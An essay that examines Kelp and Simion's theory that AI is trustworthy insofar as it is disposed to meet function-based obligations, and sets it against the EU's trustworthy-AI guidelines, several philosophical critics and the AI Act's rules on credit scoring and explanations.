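# Kelp and Simion's account of trustworthiness and the EU's rules for trustworthy AI

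## What Kelp and Simion mean by trustworthy AI

Governments, companies and researchers usually use "trustworthy AI" to mean AI systems that people would be right to trust. Policy documents tend to explain the phrase with a list of desirable properties, such as safety, fairness and transparency. The philosophers Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion think these lists lack a common rationale and offer a single definition instead: an AI system is trustworthy to the degree that it is disposed to meet the obligations that come from its functions. For example, a program whose function is to detect tumours has obligations because of that function, and the more strongly it is disposed to meet them, the more trustworthy it is.

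The University of Glasgow's staff pages, *Professor Christoph Kelp* and *Professor Mona Simion*, list Kelp as director of its COGITO Epistemology Research Centre and Simion as the centre's honorary director and a professor at Oxford. They published their general theory in *What Is Trustworthiness?* (*Noûs*, 2023) and applied it to AI in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Simion and Kelp 2023). They replied to four critics in *Trustworthy AI* (Kelp and Simion 2024), which appeared online in December 2024 and then in the 2025 volume of the *Asian Journal of Philosophy*.

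The motive for the account is partly practical. Patients and doctors who do not trust a diagnostic system will probably ignore its recommendations, including those that would have helped. Simion and Kelp hold that trusting such a system is rational only if it is trustworthy, so someone has to work out what makes a system trustworthy.

### Trust and reliance

Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something else. Reliance is counting on something to behave in a certain way, as people do with chairs, bus timetables and the weather. To show what trust adds, Kelp and Simion borrow a case from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. A colleague, John, brings extra sandwiches to work every day. You may come to rely on him to bring them, and feel disappointed on the day he doesn't. But you would not be justified in feeling betrayed, since John never owed you lunch. His habit supports a prediction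 that he will bring more sandwiches, while trust involves a normative expectation, which requires a norm that puts him under a duty to bring them.

A small change to the story supplies one. In the version in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, an Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Simion co-wrote, the two colleagues enjoy eating together. One describes the plans for tomorrow, and the other says they look forward to it. Turning up with no food now calls for an apology. Distrust works the same way. Nobody relies on a table to tell the time, but it would be odd to say that anyone distrusts it. This example comes from the University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment*.

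### Goodwill, virtue and commitment

Philosophers disagree about what the further ingredient is. Annette Baier (1986) held that a trustworthy person keeps commitments reliably and does so out of goodwill towards whoever is trusting them. For Nancy Potter (2002), the ingredient was a virtue, a settled character trait that leads a person to take proper care of what others entrust to them. Simion and Kelp object that both views assume that anything trustworthy has a human psychology. We ask whether a self-driving car or a factory robot is trustworthy, and the answer could still be yes or no even if we became certain that cars and robots have no will or character.

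Someone who thinks trustworthiness requires goodwill can answer that people who call cars trustworthy simply mean that they are reliable. Fei Song defends the goodwill requirement in *Network of AI and trustworthy*. Song holds that current AI can only be reliable, but that we can properly trust the network around it, provided that the members with goodwill are trustworthy and the machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion reply that people take themselves to trust their own well-maintained car and distrust the neighbour's wreck, so Song must explain why everybody is mistaken. They add that a network can be racist or sexist in its effects even if everyone in it means well and every machine works, and that nobody should trust such a network. This second objection weakens Song's positive proposal. The first is less decisive because everyday speech is loose, and Hawley thought it inappropriate to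 feel betrayed by a shelf that gives way under a vase.

On this account, some objects can be trusted and not merely relied on, which some readers will find hard to accept. A shelf passes the test of normative expectation because it has a function, and so there is something it ought to do, unlike the weather, which has no function and can only be relied on. Kelp and Simion accept this consequence for AI. If betrayal is the violation of a normative expectation, they see nothing strange in an AI system betraying someone.

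On Hawley's own account, trustworthy people avoid unfulfilled commitments by being cautious about making new ones and diligent about keeping old ones. Their reasons for keeping them don't matter, so the account looks like a better fit for machines than one that depends on psychology. An AI system makes no promises, but its design might stand in for them, so that a cancer-diagnosis system is "committed" to doing whatever its designers meant it to do. Simion and Kelp develop this extension of Hawley's view and then argue against it.

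If a machine's commitments come from its design plan, flaws in that plan don't make it less trustworthy. A cancer-diagnosis system whose design leaves it unable to recognise the most ordinary tumours still works as its plan lays down, so it keeps all its commitments and counts as just as trustworthy as a rival that finds those tumours. If the designers add a line that makes the program crash whenever it meets an ordinary tumour, the system keeps a commitment by crashing. Hawley's account can fault people for failing to make commitments they should have made, because becoming a friend or taking a job brings meta-commitments, which are commitments to make further commitments later. A diagnostic system might likewise take on meta-commitments by belonging to the kind "cancer-diagnosis system". But those would have to come from a design plan for the whole kind, and only particular products have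 design plans.

On Hawley's view, one way to be trustworthy is to make no commitments, because you then have none to break. A self-driving car that won't take on the job of driving you to City Hall, or any other job, would therefore count as trustworthy. Simion and Kelp find this car less trustworthy than one that accepts the trip and sometimes fails.

All but the last of these cases work only if the commitments are in the design plan. A defender of Hawley could instead attribute them to the company that sells the product as a cancer detector, in which case the missed tumour does break a commitment. But the commitment is the company's, so it is the company that is untrustworthy. Calling the machine itself untrustworthy requires a norm that applies to the machine.

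### The definitions

Kelp and Simion keep the idea that trustworthy people do what they ought to do, but drop every requirement about motive. They first define trustworthiness for a single kind of action, which philosophers abbreviate as "phi". Someone is maximally trustworthy to phi if and only if they have a maximally strong disposition to fulfil their obligations to phi.

Simion and Willard-Kyle (2023), in *Trust, trustworthiness, and obligation*, explain the theory using the example of washing dishes. A person is maximally trustworthy when it comes to washing the dishes if they have the strongest possible disposition to wash them when obliged to. The more likely they are to wash the dishes, given the obligation and suitable conditions, the stronger the disposition. Because the conditions must be suitable, a disposition is not the same as a track record. If one friend turns up to ten lunches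 out of ten, and another misses only the tenth because a sudden lockdown closed off the neighbourhood, the two are equally trustworthy.

Hardly anyone comes near maximal trustworthiness, so Kelp and Simion next define degrees of trustworthiness. The closer someone is to maximal trustworthiness to phi, the higher their degree of trustworthiness to phi. For example, George neglects the dishes when the Eurovision final is on and when he is about to finish a book, while Ann neglects them only for Eurovision. Ann is closer to the maximum, so she is more trustworthy than George about the dishes.

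People also call someone trustworthy without mentioning a degree. In Kelp and Simion's theory, this is true if the person's degree of trustworthiness passes a threshold. The threshold depends on the context, and the theory doesn't specify it. For example, it is higher for professional dishwashers in a restaurant than for teenagers washing dishes at home.

Often the claim covers more than one task, and then the threshold has both a breadth, which is the range of actions that count, and a depth, which is how strong the disposition must be for each. Attributive trustworthiness is trustworthiness as a member of a kind, as in "Ann is a trustworthy physician". The kind determines the candidate actions, such as diagnosing and prescribing. Which of these count depends on the speakers' practical interests, so Ann's patients and the hospital's stakeholders may have different actions in mind. Once the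 actions are settled, the context determines the depth. "Ann is trustworthy" names no kind, so which actions count depends entirely on the speakers' interests. Simion and Kelp also allow that several different sets of actions might each be enough, so two people can both be trustworthy while being disposed to perform different actions.

The obligations in these definitions need not be moral. In an example from Simion and Willard-Kyle, a professional thief could be maximally trustworthy at fulfilling contracts to obtain illicit goods. If someone has no obligation to do something, the question of whether they are trustworthy to do it arises only trivially. Simion and Kelp apply the same definitions to AI, except that the obligations that count are those that come from the norms of the system's functions.

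### How an artefact comes to have obligations

Kelp and Simion's argument that a machine can have obligations begins with the heart. Hearts benefited our ancestors by pumping blood, and that benefit helps explain why hearts still exist. Pumping blood is therefore the heart's etiological function, a function that a thing has because of the history of its type. In normal conditions, which include being connected to veins and arteries, a heart reliably pumps blood by beating at a certain rate. A heart that beats at the wrong rate is malfunctioning. Kelp and Simion derive a two-part norm from the heart's function. The heart should beat at the right rate, and when it does so in normal conditions, it should pump blood.

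Artefacts start out with a different sort of function, a design function, which is whatever the designer intended them to do. An artefact can have a design function without ever performing it; Simion and Kelp mention the Museum of Failed Inventions, which is full of such objects. By this standard, an artefact works properly when it works as its designer intended. Many artefacts later acquire an etiological function as well. Kitchen knives, for example, were designed to cut, and they are still around partly because earlier knives did cut and people benefited. A kitchen knife is therefore subject to two sets of norms, one from its design and one from its history.

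Design norms and etiological norms usually agree. They conflict when someone designs an artefact to work in a way that does not reliably fulfil its function. In that case, according to Simion and Kelp, the etiological norms override the design norms, because reliable fulfilment takes priority in anything that has a function, and only the etiological norms secure it. They add that designers tend to build the more reliable way of working into later generations of the product. But what designers tend to do cannot by itself show which norm should take priority, so the argument depends on the first reason. The rule also cannot correct a bad design in the first artefact of its type, which has only a design function and no history to supply etiological norms.

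The cancer-diagnosis system that cannot recognise common tumours works as designed, because its designers left that ability out. But earlier systems of its type did recognise tumours, which helps explain why hospitals still have such systems. The system therefore has a function-based obligation to recognise common tumours, but no disposition to meet it. Its design norms and etiological norms conflict, and the etiological ones prevail, so the system is malfunctioning even though it meets its specification. A normal system meets both this obligation and those of its design, so it is more trustworthy as a diagnostic system.

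This also addresses the commitment account's problem of the missing norm, because a kind's history can supply one even though the kind has no design plan. Much then depends on how one describes the kind. If the same program is classed under "systems for rare tumours", the history of ordinary cancer diagnosis may not provide any norm for it. Simion and Kelp give no rule for choosing the description.

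### Choi's objections

In *The Trustworthiness of AI*, Dong-yong Choi disputes the step from function to obligation. Imagine that a bioengineer creates a human being with a mind set on navigating vehicles for life, and that she survives thanks to her skill at it. She was designed to navigate and has a history of doing so usefully, but nobody would conclude that she has an obligation to navigate. Choi argues that the AI in a satnav is in the same position, so its functions don't give it obligations either. Choi considers several repairs to the account. One appeals to the system's own goals, but that would show only that navigating is rational for it, not that it is obliged to navigate. Another treats good navigation as a virtue of the machine, but this repair is unavailable to Simion and Kelp because they doubt that AI can have virtues.

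Kelp and Simion reply that they never claimed that things have an obligation to fulfil their functions. Their claim is that it ought to be the case that a thing fulfils its function when it functions normally in normal conditions. A GPS unit that nobody installs violates no obligation, because it is not in normal conditions. A unit in a car that nobody drives violates none either, because it is in normal conditions but is not functioning.

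This corrects Choi's statement of the view, but it doesn't explain why the engineered navigator's origins should bind her when she is at the wheel in normal conditions. A natural reply is that she "ought" to navigate well only in the thin sense that applies to hearts. She can navigate well or badly by the standard of her function, but no duty in the ordinary sense follows. This is plausible, but it also means that "obligation" has a weaker sense for AI than it did in the case of John and the sandwiches, where a duty to another person made the difference between trust and reliance.

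Choi's other objection concerns supererogation, which is doing more than duty requires. Choi compares a device that has an obligation to navigate with one that has no such obligation but navigates anyway, with an equally strong disposition. Choi thinks the second is at least as trustworthy as the first and probably more so, but on the obligation account its navigating does not count towards trustworthiness. Kelp and Simion reply that on most theories of supererogation, a supererogatory act is in some sense obligatory, so a disposition to perform it does count. If the act is entirely optional, they deny that a disposition to perform it adds to trustworthiness. For example, two nurseries might have identical records, except that one gives the children a sticker every Friday. A parent may prefer that nursery, but it is no more trustworthy than the other.

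The nursery case is convincing. The appeal to theories of supererogation works better for people than for machines, because the extra obligation would have to come from morality, and for AI the definition counts only obligations that come from functions. J. Adam Carter, another of the four critics, accepts that functions create obligations. He worries instead about recommender systems that spread conspiracy theories while doing exactly what their function requires.

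## The 2019 Ethics Guidelines and their seven requirements

One of the lists that Simion and Kelp cite comes from the European Union. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. According to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments on it, and presented the final Guidelines on 8 April 2019. The Guidelines are voluntary and are not law.

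### How the Guidelines build trustworthy AI

The expert group describes trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, in both a technical and a social sense of robustness. It considers each of these three components necessary but not sufficient on its own. The group concentrates on ethics and robustness and leaves the law to other documents.

The ethical part begins with fundamental rights, from which the group draws four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. Explicability covers openness about how a system works and why it produces its results. The group accepts that these principles can conflict and offers no formula for resolving such cases. Predictive policing, for example, might reduce crime but intrude on people's liberty.

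The principles then lead to seven requirements, which Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, summarise in more detail:

1. Human agency and oversight: the system supports people's own decisions, and someone can supervise it.
2. Technical robustness and safety: it is accurate, reliable and secure, and there are plans for when it fails.
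3. Privacy and data governance: it respects privacy, and its data are sound and properly managed.
4. Transparency: people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and can trace and understand its results.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: it does not unfairly disadvantage anyone, and it is accessible.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: its wider effects are acceptable, including those on future generations.
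7. Accountability: auditors can examine it, someone answers for its results, and people it harms can obtain redress.

The group regards the seven requirements as equally important and says the list is not exhaustive. In 2020 it published the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a set of questions that organisations can ask themselves under the same seven headings. Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum (2025), in *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms (Position Paper)*, find that the Assessment List's glossary still leaves room for interpretation. They expect developers to have trouble turning such principles into technical decisions, as happened with the EU's data protection law.

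The group adopts a definition of trust from earlier research, as a set of beliefs about benevolence, competence, integrity and predictability, a willingness to depend on someone in a risky situation, or both. It concedes that people don't usually ascribe trustworthiness to machines, but does so anyway. The philosopher Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) identifies three objects of trust in the Guidelines: the technology, the designers and organisations behind it, and the wider social and technical systems in which it operates. The group therefore wants both the machine and the people to be trustworthy. A machine can be competent and predictable, but it is much less clear what it would mean for one to have benevolence or integrity.

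### Two complaints about lists

Simion and Kelp have two objections to lists of this kind. First, even if a list picked out all the trustworthy systems and no others, we would still not know why it contains these properties. If someone proposed keeping explainability and removing transparency, we could not tell from the list whether they were right. Second, relying on the list is risky in practice, because it might fit only the standard examples its compilers had in mind. Anyone who applied it to an unusual system could then trust a bad one or reject a good one.

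This is a little unfair to the expert group, which based its requirements on the four principles and the rights behind them. But those rights explain why AI systems ought to be fair or private, not why fairness or privacy makes them worthy of trust. Someone could support all seven requirements as good policy and still think "trustworthy" is the wrong word for a system that meets them.

The other complaint is that the listed properties may amount only to reliability. This is more plausible for robustness than for accountability, which already concerns what people owe one another. Still, a system can have even a morally attractive property without owing it to anyone. For example, a music player that shuffles songs at random treats all its listeners alike. It is reliably non-discriminatory, but only in the way that John reliably brought sandwiches, because its function doesn't require equal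 treatment.

Simion and Kelp propose to repair the list by basing it on a system's functions. A property belongs on the list if having it helps dispose the system to meet its function-based obligations. For instance, AI systems should be safe, just, human-centred and beneficent insofar as this amounts to working in the way that helps explain why systems of their type still exist. Each type of system therefore has a different list. The expert group also allows for context when organisations apply its requirements, but it keeps all seven for every system, whereas Simion and Kelp's method can remove a requirement altogether.

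Di Scala and colleagues also want to connect requirements with functions, but by a function they mean what a component does, such as ranking items or predicting labels. Developers would describe each component in these terms and record which of the seven requirements it supports or harms. A recommender, for example, might support robustness by being consistent and harm fairness by favouring items that are already popular. Their proposal takes the seven requirements as given, whereas Simion and Kelp would first have to show that a recommender's function gives it an obligation to be fair.

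### Which requirements follow from a system's function

Simion and Kelp quote the seven requirements but don't discuss them one by one. They assess only a few properties that overlap with the list, so readers must infer most of what their account implies about the requirements.

Technical robustness and safety fit the account best. Simion and Kelp endorse safety, so long as it is part of proper functioning. Their account also readily implies that every system must be accurate and reliable at its task, since a system that gives erratic results is poorly disposed to do what it should. Security against attack is harder to derive, because function-based obligations apply in normal conditions, and those would hardly include a tumour detector receiving a scan doctored by a hacker. Security is easier to derive for a fraud detector, because people try to deceive fraud detectors every day.

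Simion and Kelp endorse justice with the same proviso, so fairness seems to be a requirement for only some systems. A court translation program may remain in use partly because it serves both sides equally well. Another type of system may remain in use because it is accurate on average, in which case its errors about a small minority might not violate any function-based obligation. This result is uncomfortable for an account of trustworthy AI, and it matters most in credit scoring.

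Simion and Kelp say that whether an AI system must be transparent depends on the system. A credit-scoring system, they think, plausibly has an obligation to be explainable, but a diagnostic system need not be particularly explainable to patients. The function of an explanation is to produce understanding, and they argue that laypeople can gain little or no understanding of complicated medical diagnostics, however much anyone explains. This is too strong as a general claim, since a patient who can't follow the statistics may still understand that the program flagged a shadow because of its ragged edge. The argument also covers only patients. A radiologist could use a good explanation to catch a mistake, so perhaps the same system ought to be explainable to doctors, if helping doctors in this way is part of how such systems have proved useful.

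Transparency also includes telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. Simion and Kelp don't discuss this duty, and it doesn't seem to follow from the functions of most AI systems. A customer-service program might resolve complaints just as well if callers thought it was a person. The duty to tell them would then belong to the company that runs the program.

Simion and Kelp take no position on privacy. A tumour detector that leaked patients' records could still find every tumour, so the leak would not make it worse at its diagnostic function. A program for storing medical records is different, because keeping them confidential is part of its function. Data governance is mostly a task for people, although a developer who trains a system on bad data will probably also make it worse at its function.

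Human oversight involves both the system and the people around it. Simion and Kelp accept that AI should be human-centred where this is part of functioning properly. This suggests that a system meant to advise doctors should leave them able to reject its advice, while an automatic emergency brake has no obligation to wait for approval. Oversight also requires a supervisor with enough time, training and authority to intervene, and the hospital or company has to provide one.

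The remaining two requirements apply almost entirely to people, though this too is an inference. Simion and Kelp say that AI should be beneficent, again with their proviso, but a tumour detector is no less trustworthy as a detector because it uses a lot of electricity. The people who build and run it are responsible for limiting the environmental damage. Accountability falls even more clearly on people, because a system can keep logs for auditors to inspect but can't compensate anyone or answer for a decision.

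On this reading, much of the expert group's list consists of duties for developers, operators and regulators. The Open Knowledge Foundation, a non-profit that promotes open data, reaches a similar conclusion without any theory of functions. It sorts the seven requirements into two categories, "technical performance" and "oversight and accountability", and finds that they fall overwhelmingly into the second. It objects that the phrase "trustworthy AI" draws attention to the tool and away from the people who should answer for it, and points out that nobody talks about "trustworthy planes" even though trust is essential to aviation.

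### Is "trustworthy AI" a category mistake?

Some critics think the phrase "trustworthy AI" is confused as well as misleading, because machines are the wrong kind of thing to be trustworthy. One of them, Thomas Metzinger, helped write the Guidelines. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, a newspaper article from April 2019, he describes them as a compromise he is not proud of, but also as the best in the world on the subject. In the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls the guiding idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", since only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He warns that an untrustworthy company or government with good, robust AI will simply be better at behaving unethically.

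Metzinger's title also refers to "ethics washing", which is a separate charge. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* explains it as joining an ethical debate in order to delay or prevent legislation. Companies could do this even if "trustworthy AI" were a perfectly clear idea. The EU did later legislate, and Irigoyen and colleagues describe its AI Act as building on the seven requirements.

Ryan argues at length for the conceptual objection that Metzinger's article states in a couple of sentences. He collects five conditions for trust from the philosophical literature. If you trust someone to do something, you are confident that they will do it, you believe them competent, you are vulnerable to what they do, they could betray you, and you think they have the right sort of motive. Ryan grants that AI can meet the first three. Some philosophers think these are enough, because they treat trust as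 a rational prediction about what someone will do. Ryan replies that this is only reliance. In an example he takes from Potter, a sexist employer treats his female staff well because he fears legal sanctions, so they can rely on him even though he is not trustworthy.

On the goodwill view, a trustworthy person is moved by the fact that someone is counting on them. Ryan argues that today's AI can't be moved this way because it feels nothing. Other philosophers hold that trust is an expectation about what someone ought to do. On Ryan's version of this view, the trusted party must be able to understand the expectation and must be an appropriate target of blame if they fail to meet it. AI is not an appropriate target of blame, so it can't be trusted in this sense either. Ryan also discusses the philosopher Herman Tavani's example of a robot chauffeur that refuses to run a red light on the way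 to hospital. Its owner may be disappointed, but the robot has not betrayed him, because its program left it no choice.

Ryan also raises a practical worry, that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. If carmakers could blame a crash on the car's own decisions, they would have less reason to be careful. But a maker can be to blame for an untrustworthy machine, just as an engineer can be to blame for an unsafe bridge. Ryan quotes the Guidelines' requirement for mechanisms to ensure responsibility, and reports that makers of self-driving cars are accepting responsibility. He gives no evidence that the word "trustworthy" has helped anyone avoid it.

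### Replies to the charge

Rune Nyrup, the fourth critic whom Kelp and Simion answer, agrees with them that trustworthiness is about meeting obligations and sees nothing strange in applying the word to things. People already talk about trustworthy products, data and statistical results, and fantasy novels often feature trusty swords. One could object that calling AI trustworthy might suggest that it cares, because it does jobs that people used to do, while nobody is misled about a sword. Nyrup answers that a risk of misunderstanding is a reason to develop a better theory of trustworthiness, not to exclude AI from it.

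Ordinary usage is a good answer to the claim that the phrase "trustworthy AI" is nonsense. It is less effective against Ryan, who can say that "trustworthy data" just means data one can rely on. His underlying disagreement with Kelp and Simion is about blame. All three can accept that trust involves an expectation about what someone or something ought to do. Ryan thinks we can have such an expectation only of an agent that can be held responsible, while Kelp and Simion think it is enough for the thing to have a function. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether trust can rest on the thin sense of "ought" in which a heart ought to pump blood, and the way people ordinarily talk about products doesn't settle that.

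Kelp and Simion accept that AI can betray us, but they also doubt that trust requires the possibility of betrayal. The official motto of the United States is "In God we trust", and people can trust a God whose perfect goodness and power rule out betrayal. If this is right, Ryan's fourth mark of trust is not necessary for trust. The example doesn't count against the goodwill requirement, however, since a perfectly good God has goodwill.

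Kelp and Simion give little weight to the fact that many philosophers deny that AI can be trustworthy. Those philosophers may deny it because they already accept something like the goodwill view, in which case their denial is not independent evidence for that view. This is a fair point, but people who find it obvious that AI can be trustworthy may also be relying on a theory.

The practical case for Kelp and Simion's account, that patients need to be able to trust good diagnostic systems, is weaker. Ryan could answer that patients only need good evidence that the systems are reliable. Kelp and Simion respond that people may be unwilling to rely on an AI system they don't trust. Patients may well be unwilling, but that doesn't show that AI systems can be trustworthy.

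### Trust in networks

If machines can't be trustworthy on their own, perhaps they can be part of a network that is. Song would have us trust such a network, which includes an AI system's designers, the companies involved and the surrounding institutions. The expert group takes a similar approach, except that it wants the technology itself to be trustworthy and not merely reliable.

Ryan rejects a similar proposal by Tavani and Jeff Buechner, who think we can trust mixed groups of people and artificial agents. One of their examples is an auction on eBay. Ryan says users trust the company and the people who work there to deal with fraud, but merely rely on the website and its algorithms. In practice, Ryan and Song differ little, since both want reliable machines and trustworthy people. They disagree about whether we can trust the whole network, including the machines.

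Kelp and Simion's objection about unjust networks applies only to Song's idea that good parts guarantee a trustworthy whole, so someone could avoid it by also requiring the network as a whole to be just. Kelp and Simion add that Song's proposal doesn't remove the puzzle about betrayal, because it is no more obvious that a network can betray us than that an AI system can.

Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, see a tension in the AI Act's use of the word "trust", because from a legal perspective an instrument cannot possess trust. Since the term is already established, they propose to keep it and extend it to artefacts by analogy. On their account, trustworthiness belongs to a network of relations in which humans still play a fundamental part, and not to the artefact alone. This partly agrees with Metzinger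 about the word's literal meaning, but lets lawmakers keep using it. Kelp and Simion don't need the analogy, because they hold that the artefact itself has obligations.

*The epistemologies of trust* (2026), a paper from George Washington University, offers a different explanation of why nobody can agree on a definition of "trustworthy AI". It identifies four worldviews behind the phrase. People with a technocratic outlook treat trust as something to measure, while those with a relational outlook connect it with agency and a social contract. Critical thinkers set trust against power, and pragmatists look for everyday ways of checking. The paper concludes that a rigorous framework has to be pluralistic and acknowledge the contradictions between these views.

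Kelp and Simion can accommodate part of this variety because they let the threshold for trustworthiness vary with context. A regulator and a patient can therefore apply different standards to the same system without disagreeing about what "trustworthy" means. The critical view is harder to accommodate, because someone who asks who gains power from a system may agree that it does everything its function requires and still object to the function.

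## The AI Act and the case of credit scoring

Unlike the Guidelines, the AI Act is binding law. According to the European Commission's *Article 1* page, one aim of the Act is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines dozens of terms, but "trustworthy" is not among them. The closest it comes is recital 27, which lists the Guidelines' seven requirements and encourages people to apply them. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that come before the articles and are not binding by themselves. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, considers the Guidelines the backbone of the Act's approach to trustworthiness.

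How strict the Act is depends on what a system is for. It bans a few practices, sets no rules for most AI, and permits high-risk systems if they meet a list of requirements. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, unless their purpose is to detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says they are high-risk because a credit score can deny someone the chance of a loan.

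### What the Act requires, and from when

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk systems. Under Articles 9 to 11, the provider must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable data, and document how the system works. Articles 12 and 13 require the system to keep logs and to come with instructions that let deployers interpret its output. Under Articles 14 and 15, people must be able to oversee the system, and it must be suitably accurate, robust and secure.

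Before selling the system, the provider must show that the system meets these requirements. Providers of credit scorers carry out this assessment themselves. A bank that uses such a scorer must also assess how it might affect people's fundamental rights.

None of these requirements applies to credit scoring yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation published in the Official Journal on 24 July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and the Act's other listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the amendment's preamble, the requirements were postponed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

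When the rules for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027, they will not cover scorers already on the market unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption extends to new copies if the provider sold at least one copy of the same type and model before the rules applied. A private bank could therefore buy a scorer in 2029 that has never met the Act's requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

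### Intended purpose and function

Many of these duties depend on the system's intended purpose. This is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. An intended purpose resembles a design function, because both come from what somebody wanted the system to do. However, the intended purpose has to be stated by the provider, who need not be the designer. A designer's private intention is therefore not enough to give a program an intended purpose, though it can give it a design function. A sales brochure can also give the program an intended purpose that its designers never thought of.

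Suppose a provider describes its scorer as suitable only for people with ten years of credit history, although banks want to use it for everyone. The AI Act requires the provider's data to be representative only for the stated purpose, so the provider might never test the scorer on young people or recent immigrants. Simion and Kelp's override rule lets us criticise the scorer itself. If credit scorers still exist because they helped banks to assess all sorts of applicants, this one ought to assess them too, and it is malfunctioning if it can't.

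The Act has other remedies for narrow descriptions. Providers must account for reasonably foreseeable misuse, and deployers must follow the instructions. If a bank takes a program sold for marketing and uses it to score loan applicants, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all of a provider's duties. The original provider must then supply documentation and disclose known limitations, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

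The 2026 amendment also limits the provider's say over what counts as a safety component, a part that can make a whole product high-risk. The provider's intended purpose determines whether a part has a safety function, but a part whose failure would endanger people's health or safety counts as a safety component whatever the provider intended. This is a little like the override rule, but it depends on the harm a failure could cause rather than on the history of the type.

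The override rule adds a judgement about the scorer, even when the provider and the bank have both obeyed the law. But it would be hard to enforce, because an inspector would have to find out why credit scorers still exist, which is much harder than checking a written purpose. The provider could also reply that its product belongs to a different type, "scorers for people with long credit histories".

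### Duties of people and obligations of systems

The Act sets requirements for high-risk systems and separate obligations for providers and deployers. The requirements look rather like Kelp and Simion's obligations, since they describe how a system ought to be. But the provider has the legal duty to make the system meet them, and a court can only penalise people and companies.

A provider can therefore break the law without making its scorer less trustworthy, for example by losing the technical documentation. It can also do everything the law requires and still sell a scorer that turns out to be unreliable. Kelp and Simion's account can explain what is wrong with the scorer in the second case, but not who should compensate the applicants.

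Ferrario connects the Act with a different theory of function to explain when an updated system is still the same system. Under the Act, a provider makes a "substantial modification" if it changes a system in a way not foreseen in the original assessment, and the change affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The modified system is legally new and needs a new assessment.

Ferrario's analysis builds on a theory by the philosophers Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas, who hold that an artefact's identity depends on what it is for and how it should work in its context. In Ferrario's version, an AI system remains the same system if it keeps its function, its "trustworthiness profile" and its overall level of trustworthiness. The profile is the set of requirements the system must meet to work appropriately, such as accuracy and fairness. If a provider adds an unplanned fairness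 constraint to a credit scorer, the profile changes and so does the system's identity.

Ferrario acknowledges that this view of trustworthiness descends from Hawley's. On this view, an AI system deserves trust if it upholds the commitments that go with its intended functioning. The view therefore seems open to Simion and Kelp's objection that a badly designed system might lack commitments it should have had. Ferrario has a partial answer, because the profile can include informal requirements from the system's context as well as what its designers planned. Ferrario also wants providers to state intended purposes precisely enough for others to test them. This would make an overly narrow purpose easier to notice, but it would not explain why the purpose should be wider.

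Ferrario finds that the Act has no criterion for deciding whether two systems on the market at once are the same system. The 2026 amendment makes this gap more important, because the exemption for older systems covers new copies of the same "type and model", a phrase the amendment does not define.

### Do credit scorers owe explanations?

Simion and Kelp think that credit scorers ought to be explainable because people need to know why a bank rejected their mortgage application so that they can improve their credit score. This is a good reason for someone to explain the decision to them. But on Simion and Kelp's own account, the scorer is obliged to explain it only if explaining is part of its function, or part of how it performs that function reliably.

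Banks presumably use credit scorers because scorers make lending cheaper and reduce bad loans. If so, the lenders' profit explains why scorers still exist, and a scorer that gives no reasons can be just as profitable. Explanations might even reduce profits, if applicants used them to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay.

One reply is that borrowers benefit too. Someone who has just moved to a new town can get a loan from a bank where nobody knows her. But an accurate score helps her whether or not anyone explains it. A better reply is that explanations help rejected applicants become good customers, which is profitable in the long run. That would make explaining part of the function only if it has helped to keep scorers in use, and Simion and Kelp give no evidence that it has.

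The law could also make explaining part of a credit scorer's function. If regulators remove opaque scorers from the market, then in twenty years the remaining scorers will exist partly because they can explain their scores. Even sooner, designers who want to comply will intend their scorers to be explainable, which creates an obligation through design. But in both cases the obligation comes from the law, so it can't be the reason for passing the law.

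The right to an explanation in EU law holds regardless of why scorers exist. The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out the AI Act's version. It covers most kinds of listed high-risk system, and applies when a deployer bases a decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Someone who thinks the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can require the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected applicant therefore has a claim against the bank, not the scorer. The bank might be able to meet that claim even if the scorer explains nothing, provided its staff can work out how the decision was made.

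The 2026 amendment did not change Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The article may not have much effect on credit scoring yet, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them do not apply to credit scoring until December 2027. Read literally, the exemption for older systems also seems to extend to Article 86, so a bank with an older scoring system might never owe anyone an explanation under the Act.

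Applicants can also use data protection law, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, suggests that the new right may therefore have limited practical effect.

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the data protection right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a judgment of February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to the customer's data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. If the firm thinks the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed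 information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

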